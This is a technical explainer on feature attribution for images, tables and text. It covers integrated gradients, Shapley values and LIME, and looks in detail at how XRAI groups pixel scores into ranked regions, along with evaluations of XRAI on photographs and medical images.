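# Grouping Features into Regions for Explanations of Images, Tables and Text

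## What an attribution is and why scores are grouped

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. An attribution is a set of scores that measure how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The smallest parts, called features, are the pixels of an image, the columns of a table, or the tokens of a text (the words or pieces of words that a language model reads). If a model $f$ takes $d$ features and returns one number, an attribution is a list of $d$ numbers, one per feature. For a classifier, the returned number is usually the score or probability of one class. A generative language model returns text, so someone has to choose a number to represent it. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses the average log probability of the output tokens as one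 option.

Three examples show what the scores look like for an image, a table row and a sentence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few pixels that appeared to be lesions, and were positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient record, where sneezing and headache count for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also explains a model that predicts what type of answer a question calls for. For questions such as "how many townships have a population above 50?", the scores identified "how many" as the trigger for a numeric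 answer. They also showed that the model wrongly treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

All such scores compare the input with a baseline, an input that represents missing information, such as a black image, the average value of a column, or a mask token or vector of zeros in place of a word. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and the baseline is one of the assumptions they want researchers to report.

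### Integrated gradients

The gradient of a model's output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes slightly. At the input, this gradient can be zero even when the feature is important. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although moving from the baseline $x' = 0$ to the input changes the output by 1.

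Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

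This is an instance of a general property called completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). A pixel with a score of 0.02 accounts for 0.02 of the rise in the output. Completeness also lets practitioners check the computation, which approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. A drawback of the factor $(x_i - x_i')$ is that any feature whose value equals the baseline scores exactly zero, so black pixels always score zero when the baseline is black.

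### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are features. One adds them to the baseline one at a time, notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins, and averages that change over all possible orders. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. Then

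$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

Suppose a model predicts a house price of 300 (in thousands) with no information, 360 given the size alone, 340 given the location alone and 420 given both. Size adds 60 if it comes first and 80 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 70. Location adds 40 or 60, so its value is 50. The two values add up to 120, the difference between 420 and 300. The separate effects, 60 and 40, add up to only 100. The remaining 20 is an interaction, an effect that size and location have only together, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

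The formula doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. An absent feature can be replaced with a baseline value, or with values typical of cases that share the features still present. Sarpong and Commey note that these two definitions agree only when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that once the treatment of absent features is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets a score of zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more.

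The choice of method is still unsettled. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value all along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley method gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who constructed this example, call a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

### Perturbation with a fitted linear model

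LIME, the method of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, needs no gradients, only the ability to query the model. It begins by cutting the input into units that a person can recognise. In a text these are words. In an image they are superpixels, small patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. LIME then makes many altered copies of the input with a random selection of units switched off, and records the model's output for each copy. Finally it fits a linear model that predicts the output from the list of units still present, with more weight on copies close to the original. In the default version the fit minimises

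$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \pi_k \bigl(f(x^{(k)}) - \beta^\top z^{(k)}\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert \beta \rVert^2$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th altered copy, $z^{(k)}$ is its list of ones and zeros for units present and absent, $\pi_k$ is its weight, and the last term discourages large coefficients. The coefficients $\beta$ are the scores. According to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the image version by default makes 1,000 copies, switches each superpixel off with probability ½ and fills the gap with the superpixel's mean colour. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) applies the same recipe to document images ten years after its invention.

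The units limit what LIME can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of superpixels can explain that label, because sepia tone is a property of the whole picture. LIME's scores also depend on how the regression weights the copies. Lundberg and Lee showed that the regression returns Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, which is heaviest on copies with almost everything or almost nothing present. LIME's own weights do not produce Shapley values, and its scores need not add up to the model's output.

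Attribution methods often rank features differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

### Perturbation curves

Nobody has true scores to compare an attribution with, so researchers test its ranking of the input's parts on the model. They remove or restore the parts in order of importance and plot the model's output after each step. This plot, called a perturbation curve, is the most common measure of faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model responds to.

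Petsiuk and colleagues used two forms of it in *RISE* (2018). The deletion form starts from the full input and removes the top-ranked parts first. A good ranking makes the output drop sharply, which leaves a small area under the curve. The insertion form starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the top-ranked parts first, so a good ranking makes the output rise early. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) recounts one of their examples, in which hiding about 4% of the pixels changed the classification.

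The same test works on text with small changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens at each step and plots how often the predicted class flips, so a larger deletion area is better. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) removes up to 20% of the preceding units of text and measures how much the log probability of the text that follows falls.

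Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests because an image with pixels removed may resemble nothing in the training data, and the output may fall for that reason alone. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for this reason, since deletion's early steps stay close to the real image while insertion starts far from it. However, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) found that deletion scores vary widely with the baseline used to replace the deleted pixels. Insertion scores varied much less, but the paper does not treat this as an advantage, because insertion rewards whichever ranking makes the image resemble the training data in the fewest steps.

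Insertion favours scores that spread over a wide area. *Making Sense of Dependence* reports that its method did better on insertion with a coarser grid of patches and better on deletion with a sharper map. The result for a grouped explanation can therefore change with the size of the units, even when the model stays the same.

### Reasons for grouping

The score of a single feature can be close to arbitrary. In *XRAI*, which introduced the region-based method of that name, Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) tested IG on two-pixel images. They built functions that equal 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and take random values below 0.5 at every other point of a grid. Both pixels matter equally around the peak, but for some of these functions IG gave one pixel a score of zero because of random values far from the peak. The two scores still summed to 1.

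This gives only limited support for using regions, because the two pixels are the whole image and completeness fixes the sum of their scores. Nothing fixes the sum for a region that is only part of a photograph. For real images, the paper relies on observation. In a picture of a cat and a dog, the pixel scores for the class "cat" were a mixture of positive and negative, but they added up to a positive number inside the box around the cat and a negative one inside the box around the dog.

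Dependence between features causes a related problem in tables. If ten columns are copies of one another and together drive a prediction, each gets a tenth of the credit and none stands out. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) describes how the joint contribution of strongly dependent features splits into many small Shapley values, which a reader can interpret only by knowing how the features depend on each other.

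Some attribution methods require far more computation than others. The exact Shapley formula has $2^{d-1}$ terms for each of $d$ features, or 512 terms per feature for ten features and about 524,000 for twenty. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas put the practical limit at one or two dozen features, and calculate that sorting 50 columns into 5 groups cuts the work by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews approximations that use regression, random sampling and shortcuts for particular types of model. IG does not have this problem because the number of gradient calls it needs does not grow with the number of features. With large language models, each altered copy requires another query, often a paid one, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues tie the number of copies to the number of text units (ten per unit, for example), whereas LIME's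 default is in the thousands.

Scores are also grouped because people have to read them. An image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common input size, has 89,401 scores per colour channel. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that no user can make sense of a prediction from hundreds or thousands of weights, and they cap the number of units in an explanation. Kapishnikov and colleagues cite earlier work for the claims that regions are easier to understand than pixels and that clutter increases mental effort, but they did not test readers. Grouping shortens the list, but, as Jullum and colleagues concede, a group can hide the one feature that mattered.

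### Groups, scores and rankings

A method that explains by groups must define which groups it allows. For images, LIME uses superpixels that never overlap, while XRAI uses a pool of overlapping segments. For tables, Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping columns by meaning or by statistical dependence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide text into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words, using the finer units only where someone wants more detail.

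Each group then needs a score. A summed score is the total of the scores of the group's features, while a joint score comes from adding or removing the whole group at once. The two can differ even for a product of two features. Let $f = x_1 \cdot x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, which rises evenly from 0 to 1 along the line from baseline to input, so IG gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5, and by symmetry $x_2$ gets the same. Adding either feature alone to the baseline leaves the output at 0, but removing either one from the full input lowers the output from 1 to 0. If each feature forms its own group, its correct score is therefore 0.5 under IG, 0 when the group is added to the baseline, and 1 when it is removed from the input.

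If the two features form one group, the disagreement vanishes: the summed score is 1, and adding or removing the pair changes the output by 1. The trouble comes from group boundaries that cut through an interaction. With $f = x_1 \cdot x_2 \cdot x_3$, the same kind of baseline and input, and the first two features in one group, the summed scores are ⅔ for the pair and ⅓ for $x_3$. Shapley values computed with the two groups as players are ½ each. (Jullum and colleagues prove that summed and joint Shapley scores coincide if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent.)

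Garreau and Mardaoui found the same effect in LIME's joint scores. They analysed a detector that returns 1 when all the pixels of a certain shape are bright. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1. If it spans two, each scores about 0.5, even when one contains only a small part of the shape. If it spans $p$ superpixels, each scores roughly $1/2^{p-1}$, so the scores of three superpixels add up to about 0.75.

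Garreau and Mardaoui measured how much the two kinds of score differ in real networks. For 1,000 images per dataset, they compared the top five superpixels by LIME coefficient with the top five by IG score summed over each superpixel. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one list. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a twelve-layer network on the same small images, and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier, on photographs. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists shared two or three of their five superpixels, while a random list would score about 0.05. Interactions may not explain the whole gap, since LIME and IG also probe the model at different points, but summing is clearly a safer shortcut for simple models than for complex ones.

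Ranking the regions also requires a choice between total score and score per pixel. Suppose one region of 10,000 pixels has a total score of 0.4 and another of 500 pixels has a total of 0.1. The large region ranks first by total score, but the small one has five times the score per pixel. XRAI ranks regions by score per area. LIME's usual picture highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, whatever their size, and leaves out those that count against the prediction.

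## How XRAI turns pixel scores into regions

XRAI finds the regions of an image that count most towards a classifier's prediction. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Vertex Explainable AI* gives the full name as "eXplanation with Ranked Area Integrals". XRAI scores every pixel with integrated gradients and separately divides the image into many overlapping segments. It then adds segments to the explanation one at a time, always choosing the one with the highest score per pixel, and ranks them in the order it added them.

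Kapishnikov and colleagues developed XRAI at Google after single-pixel scores failed a test that they thought any attribution method should pass. The test rests on a weak requirement. If setting feature $x_i$ to zero, with all other features fixed, changes the output by $\Delta y$, then for some small positive $\epsilon$

$$\mathrm{attr}(x_i) \ge \epsilon \, \Delta y$$

A feature that matters may therefore get a score that is much too low, but it may not get zero.

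The two-pixel functions described earlier, each a smooth surface with its peak at (127, 127), test this requirement. The gradient at the peak is zero, so methods that use only the gradient at the input give both pixels a score of zero. IG avoids that problem but adds up slopes along the whole diagonal from (0, 0) to (127, 127), including those of random bumps far from the peak. A downward slope in the $x_1$ direction early on the diagonal can cancel everything $x_1$ gains near the peak. Kapishnikov and colleagues argue that behaviour so far from the input shouldn't affect the score. They add that, in practice, a different random initialisation or learning rate could produce such differences between two networks. Their remedy, XRAI, relies on the combined scores of regions instead.

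### The pool of segments

XRAI segments the image with Felzenszwalb's graph-based algorithm, which joins neighbouring pixels of similar colour. A scale parameter controls the size of the segments. XRAI runs the algorithm six times, with the scale set to 50, 100, 150, 250, 500 and 1200, and pools all the segments. Each run covers the whole image, so the pool covers it about six times, and a small segment such as an eye can lie inside a larger one such as a head. Kapishnikov and colleagues used several scales so that the result would not depend on one setting or on the quality of the segmentation, though a different segmentation algorithm would still produce a different pool.

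XRAI discards segments of fewer than 20 pixels and widens the rest by 5 pixels on every side. Segment borders usually follow edges in the image, and the pixel scores on both sides of a thin edge often belong together, so the widening brings both sides into the segment. It also makes small segments much larger. For example, a 4-by-5-pixel patch grows from 20 pixels to about 200.

### Black and white baselines

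Since black pixels always score zero against a black baseline, IG credited the bright background in a photograph of a black beetle and left the centre of the beetle blank. XRAI therefore runs IG twice, once from a black image and once from a white one. If brightness $x$ goes from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the distances to the two baselines always add up to 1:

$$|x - 0| + |x - 1| = 1$$

A dark pixel with $x = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.1 in the first run and 0.9 in the second, while a bright pixel with $x = 0.9$ has weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that every pixel gets an equal chance to contribute. They rejected random baseline images because the explanation would change from run to run and a random pattern favours some pixels by chance.

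However, the equation covers only the size of the weights, and IG's weights also have a sign. The weight is $x$ for the black baseline and $x - 1$, a negative number, for the white one. If the model is linear, a pixel's gradient is a constant $g$, so its two scores are $gx$ and $g(x-1)$, and their average is $g(x - \tfrac{1}{2})$. A mid-grey pixel then scores zero however important it is, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline. The gradients of a real network differ along the two lines, so the scores of grey pixels need not cancel exactly, but the equation does not rule out cancellation.

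### Choosing the regions

XRAI starts with an empty mask $M$, the set of pixels chosen so far. For every segment $s$ in the pool it computes a gain, which is the average score of the pixels that the segment would add:

$$g_s = \frac{1}{|s \setminus M|} \sum_{i \in s \setminus M} A_i$$

Here $A_i$ is the score of pixel $i$, and $s \setminus M$ is the part of the segment outside the mask. XRAI adds the segment with the highest gain to the mask and removes it from the pool. It then recomputes the gains and repeats until the mask covers the image or the pool is empty. The user can stop at any share of the image area. In a photograph of two goldfinches, for example, the top 3% of the area showed one bird and the top 10% showed both.

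This example applies the procedure to a strip of eight pixels. Their scores are 0.30, 0.20, −0.05, 0.09, 0, 0, −0.10 and 0, and the pool has four segments.

| Segment | Gain in round 1 | Gain in round 2 | Gain in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | **0.25** | in the mask | in the mask |
| {1, 2, 3} | 0.15 | −0.05 | no new pixels |
| {3, 4, 5} | 0.013 | **0.013** | in the mask |
| {5, 6, 7, 8} | −0.025 | −0.025 | **−0.033** |

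XRAI picks {1, 2}, then {3, 4, 5}, then {5, 6, 7, 8}. The segment {1, 2, 3} has the second-highest gain at the start, but once pixels 1 and 2 are in the mask, it would add only pixel 3, whose score is negative. Pixel 3 still enters in the second round because it shares a segment with pixel 4. The final explanation therefore can't separate pixel 3, which counts against the prediction, from pixel 4, which counts for it.

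A footnote in the XRAI paper describes another gain rule, which averages over the union $s \cup M$, including pixels already in the mask. The printed algorithm uses subtraction, but Kapishnikov and colleagues report their results with the union rule and note that subtraction can produce better ones. The two rules give different results on the eight-pixel strip. After {1, 2}, the union averages are 0.15 for {1, 2, 3}, 0.108 for {3, 4, 5} and 0.067 for {5, 6, 7, 8}. The union rule therefore takes {1, 2, 3} second, and pixel 3, which has a negative score, enters the mask before pixel 4. Pixels 1 and 2 contribute most of the average, so adding a segment with only one new pixel can't lower it much. As a result, the union rule tends to favour small additions.

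### Does completeness justify the ranking?

The argument for adding up pixel scores relies on completeness. Kapishnikov and colleagues imagine adding a cat to an empty picture, which raises the output for "cat" from near 0 to 1. Adding a dog then lowers it to 0.6. They reason that, by completeness, the cat's pixels must have a positive total, the dog changes the total by −0.4, and an irrelevant background barely changes it.

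But completeness, as noted earlier, fixes only the total over the whole image (0.6 here) and not the cat's share of it. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, a later paper by a partly overlapping team, acknowledge that completeness defines the sum of the scores and not their individual values. A small model of the cat and dog shows the difference. Let $c$ and $d$ stand for how visible the cat and the dog are, from 0 to 1, and let

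$$f = c\,(1 - 0.4\,d)$$

This function gives 1 for the cat alone and 0.6 for both animals, exactly as in the story. But IG gives the cat 0.8 and the dog −0.2. The dog lowers the score by 0.4 if it is added after the cat but has no effect if it is added first, and IG averages the two cases. The signs and ranking of the two regions are still right.

The order can also be wrong. Suppose a picture shows two birds on a branch, and the model adds 0.6 to the output if it can see at least one bird and 0.4 if it can see the branch. With $a$ and $b$ for the birds and $r$ for the branch,

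$$f = 0.6\,(a + b - ab) + 0.4\,r$$

IG splits the credit for the birds, so each gets 0.3, while the branch gets 0.4. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. If the three regions have the same area, XRAI ranks the branch first, although either bird alone would raise the output to 0.6 and the branch alone only to 0.4. Ranking regions by their summed scores is therefore a heuristic. It is exact if the regions do not interact, but in image classifiers they generally do, so XRAI has to be justified by experiments.

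### Performance Information Curves

For those experiments, Kapishnikov and colleagues devised a new perturbation curve, the Performance Information Curve. This insertion test starts from a blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it. The blur avoids the hard border that appears around a region when everything else is blacked out, since such a border can itself change the prediction.

The curve comes in two versions. The Accuracy Information Curve (AIC) plots the share of images that the model classifies correctly. The Softmax Information Curve (SIC) plots the probability of the original class as a fraction of its value on the intact image. In both, the horizontal axis is the WebP file size of the partly sharpened image divided by the size of the original. This compressed size approximates entropy, the amount of information in the image, which nobody can measure exactly. A larger area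 under the curve is better.

Kapishnikov and colleagues rejected the more obvious choice for the horizontal axis, the share of the area that is sharp, because it heavily penalises methods that produce connected regions. A grainy map can scatter the same number of sharp pixels over a much larger part of the picture. They also point out that some pixels convey more than others. A few pixels along the edges of a cat make a recognisable sketch, while the same number in one patch of fur does not.

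These objections are reasonable, but the file-size axis is also biased. Scattered sharp pixels on a blurred background compress badly, so a grainy map increases file size quickly. Part of that increase probably comes from the speckle itself rather than from what it reveals of the image. XRAI's advantage over pixel methods on these curves may therefore partly reflect the choice of axis. *Strengthening Interpretability* (2024) uses other axes, computing AIC and SIC for ten models with normalised entropy and with MS-SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look.

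The blurred starting image also matters because it is a choice of baseline. *Back to the Baseline* tested nine baselines on a vision transformer, a network that splits the image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Across 6,000 explanations, the ranking of methods by insertion score depended more on the baseline than it had for ResNet50, an older convolutional network. The rankings from Performance Information Curves may therefore also be less stable on transformers.

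### Results on photographs

The experiments mainly compared XRAI with Grad-CAM, which already highlights coarse areas instead of single pixels. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds them up and keeps the positive part. The result has a low resolution, so enlarging it to the size of the image produces smooth blobs.

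Kapishnikov and colleagues compared nine rankings on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The table gives the area under each curve.

| Method | SIC, ResNet50 | SIC, Inception | AIC, ResNet50 | AIC, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.634 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.638 |
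| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.543 |
| Gradient × input | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.392 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 0.514 |
| Random order | 0.445 | 0.278 | 0.473 | 0.401 |

XRAI uses the same pixel scores as IG with black and white baselines, so the gap between those two rows, which ranges from 0.09 to 0.17, measures what grouping adds on these curves. The gap between XRAI and Grad-CAM is much smaller. Grad-CAM is ahead on one curve, the SIC for ResNet50 (0.760 against 0.749), and on both AICs the two methods are within 0.003 of each other, which I would call a tie. The edge detector ignores the model entirely, yet it scores 0.552 on the AIC for ResNet50, more than IG with a black baseline.

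XRAI had a clearer lead in localization, which measures how well an explanation matches an object people have outlined. AUC is the chance that a pixel inside the outline ranks above one outside it. F1 combines the share of the object that was selected with the share of the selection that lies on the object. MAE is the mean absolute error, so lower is better.

| Method | AUC | F1 | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
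| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| IG, black and white | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| IG, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |

Segments that follow the edges in a picture are bound to fit outlines better than blobs or scattered pixels, whatever the model relies on. If a model recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful explanation should highlight the snow and fail the localization test. The localization result therefore shows that XRAI outlines objects well, which is useful to a reader but is weaker evidence of faithfulness. In the example images, which fit this reading, Grad-CAM tended to expand from one spot, and with two objects it often highlighted the area between them, while XRAI could select both separately.

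The later paper, *Guided Integrated Gradients*, repeated the comparison with mixed results. Its method replaces the straight line of IG with a path that changes only the pixels with the smallest gradients at each step, to avoid noise from steep gradients on irrelevant pixels. XRAI accepts pixel scores from any source, so the paper tested it with both methods. With ordinary IG, XRAI had a lower SIC score than Grad-CAM on all three ImageNet networks (0.671 against 0.691 on MobileNet, 0.736 against 0.739 on Inception and 0.755 against 0.763 on ResNet). With Guided IG, it scored higher than Grad-CAM on all three, at 0.692, 0.752 and 0.771. On 5,000 photographs from Open Images, XRAI scored much higher than Grad-CAM even with ordinary IG, at 0.843 against 0.662.

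In the same experiments, the choice of baseline affected XRAI more than plain IG. Switching from a black baseline to a black and white pair raised the localization AUC on Inception by 0.012 for plain IG (from 0.655 to 0.667) and by 0.055 for XRAI (from 0.765 to 0.820). Two random baselines raised XRAI's AUC further, to 0.843, but the black and white pair produces the same explanation every time.

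### Medical images

Grouping did not help in every case. On 165 photographs of the retina, *Guided Integrated Gradients* reports a localization AUC of 0.833 for plain IG and 0.793 for XRAI, both with a black baseline. With black and white baselines together, the gap was smaller, at 0.824 for IG and 0.810 for XRAI. The paper suggests that sparser explanations may suit these images, which is plausible because the signs of diabetic retinopathy can be tiny and averaging over a whole segment dilutes their scores.

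XRAI located abnormalities on chest X-rays better than seven other attribution methods, but still not very well. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested the eight methods on networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia. They measured localization by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-ranked pixels lie inside the marked abnormality and cover most of it. XRAI scored highest on both tasks, with 0.224 for collapsed lungs and 0.519 for pneumonia. It was the only method that did significantly better than a fixed map, the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, which scored 0.142 and 0.465 despite being the same for every image. Networks trained to find the abnormality reached 0.404 and 0.596, and Arun and colleagues recommend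 using those when a clinic needs to know the location.

XRAI failed another of their tests, which checks whether an explanation depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. By the end, the two maps should be no more alike than those of two unrelated images. Grad-CAM passed, but XRAI's maps stayed too similar on both datasets.

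Kapishnikov and colleagues had expected XRAI to pass this kind of test because it uses IG, which depends on the network's weights. XRAI does depend on the weights through IG, but its segments come from the image alone. Two maps of the same X-ray therefore share the same possible borders whatever the network has learned, which is probably why they look alike. Arun and colleagues also trained the same architecture twice and compared the maps. XRAI's were the most consistent of the eight methods, with a similarity of 0.643 on one dataset and 0.836 on the other, though some of that consistency may come from the X-ray's segments and not from the networks.

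Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*, used XRAI's ranking to compare seven methods of scoring pixels. Their network classified chest CT scans by whether the patient had received a contrast agent, with 99.4% accuracy. For 290 scans, they had masks of the areas that reveal the agent, drawn with the help of a clinical expert. They fed each method's pixel scores into XRAI's procedure, ranked the segments by average score, and compared the top regions with the mask using the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The overlap was highest when they displayed the top 5% to 10% of the image. The masks covered 3.6% on average, so the best selection was somewhat too large.

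Ignoring the sign of the pixel scores improved XRAI's results with IG. When Brocki and colleagues used absolute values, the best Dice coefficient rose from 0.51 to 0.64 with black and white baselines, and from 0.36 to 0.63 with a black baseline. XRAI treats a negative total as evidence against the class, but in this network the pixels with negative scores often supported the correct answer, and accuracy fell quickly when those pixels were removed first. Brocki and colleagues add that the meaning of the sign is unclear in any case with two baselines, which agrees with the linear example above. But for Expected Gradients, a variant of IG that uses training images as baselines, absolute values lowered the coefficient from 0.55 to 0.42.

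Brocki and colleagues think averaging over segments of the original image loses information, because scores inside a segment can cancel out. They suggest segmenting the map of scores instead, or replacing the average with another statistic. They also found that agreement with the expert was a poor guide to faithfulness. With absolute values, IG with a black baseline ranked second of the seven on the Dice coefficient, but last when they masked pixels and measured the effect on the network's accuracy.

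The most favourable independent result for XRAI comes from photographs of skin lesions. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) compared seven methods on 500 images, using a ResNet-18 that separates melanoma from other lesions. Each score summarises the overlap between explanation and lesion (shared area divided by combined area) across 19 cut-offs for what counts as highlighted. XRAI scored 0.184, LIME 0.141, Grad-CAM 0.115 and plain IG 0.061. XRAI was ahead for lesions of every size, but only narrowly for the smallest third, where it scored 0.106 against 0.096 for a blur-based version of IG.

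The ranking also depends on the cut-off. At 0.7, LIME was slightly ahead of XRAI, 0.157 to 0.148. Grad-CAM may have been at a disadvantage because Aksoy read it from the third block of the network, while only the fourth block and the classifier had been retrained on skin images. The comparison with plain IG is also slightly uneven, since plain IG had only a black baseline.

*Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees, shows XRAI and Grad-CAM maps side by side for ten chest X-rays. The maps mostly highlighted similar areas but sometimes differed in how far the areas extended and how severe they appeared.

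### Vision transformers

All these comparisons of XRAI used convolutional networks, and there is reason to doubt that their results carry over to transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) tested 13 attribution methods on eight networks, most of them transformers of various designs. The methods' rankings on the convolutional network did not reliably hold for the others. Grad-CAM and its relatives located objects well on most networks by the usual bounding-box measure, but poorly on those with linear attention, a version of the transformer's central operation that needs less computation. A stricter measure based on objects' exact outlines showed that much of their apparent success came from the bounding boxes being too easy to hit.

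The 13 methods included IG but not XRAI. Nishankar and colleagues note that transformers computing attention within small windows can leave traces of those windows in gradient-based maps. XRAI would add up the scores in such maps within segments unrelated to the windows. This might smooth the traces away or spread them across an object, and we would need to test it to know which.

### Where XRAI is available

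The original team's XRAI code is in the *Saliency Library*, an open-source Python package from PAIR, a research group at Google. The package works with any machine-learning framework and includes the Performance Information Curves. Google Cloud also offers XRAI in its commercial service as one of three attribution methods, alongside IG and a sampled version of Shapley values. Google Cloud's *BigQuery Explainable AI overview* now lists explanations under the name Agent Platform.

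Google Cloud recommends XRAI for natural scenes with several objects, and plain IG for low-contrast images such as X-rays. The retina results give some support to this caution about medical images, but Arun and colleagues found that XRAI located abnormalities in chest X-rays better than IG did. Google Cloud's service accepts XRAI only for image models, though Kapishnikov and colleagues thought it could in principle work with any neural network, as long as there is some measure of similarity by which to cluster the input features.

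## How the choice of image segments changes the explanation

XRAI scores pixels first and then assembles regions from a pool of overlapping segments. LIME fixes the segments first, then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on copies of the image with random segments hidden, which gives each segment a single score. If a segment has a bad border, LIME cannot replace it, whereas XRAI can choose an overlapping segment with a better one.

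### What one score per segment can express

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out the scores that LIME approaches as the number of altered copies grows. If all copies have equal weight, the score of segment $j$ is

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)]\bigr)$$

where $z_j = 1$ means that segment $j$ is visible. Because LIME hides each segment in about half of the copies, this equals the average output with the segment visible minus the average output with it hidden.

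A segment that lies only partly on an object can get a misleading score. Suppose a cat covers 100 pixels, each visible cat pixel adds 0.008 to the output, and the background adds nothing. One segment contains 60 cat pixels and nothing else, so it scores 0.48. Another contains the remaining 40 cat pixels and 160 background pixels, so it scores 0.32. LIME highlights all 200 pixels of the second segment, including the 160 that have no effect. If each of those background pixels instead lowered the output by 0.002, the segment would score zero, and the explanation would omit its 40 cat pixels.

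Interactions between segments add another distortion. In the earlier shape detector example, two segments get equal scores even though one contains more of the shape than the other. The formula scores them equally because, for each segment, the average output is ½ when that segment is visible, since the other is visible half the time, and 0 when it is hidden.

The colour that LIME uses to replace a hidden segment also affects the explanation. By default this is the segment's average colour, so an evenly coloured segment looks the same whether or not it is hidden, and scores zero. If a classifier recognised a road sign by its red area, an evenly red segment would score zero, while one covering both red and white would turn pink when hidden and could score high. Garreau and Mardaoui note that an important segment can score near zero for this reason. Segmenting by colour makes the problem more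 likely because it favours evenly coloured segments.

All of this assumes that the linear model fits the classifier's outputs reasonably well. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses LIME with up to 150 segments and 1,200 copies per image, and warns that the coefficients cannot count as explanations if the fit is poor. Ribeiro and colleagues had already suggested showing users an estimate of the fit.

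### What the algorithms group together

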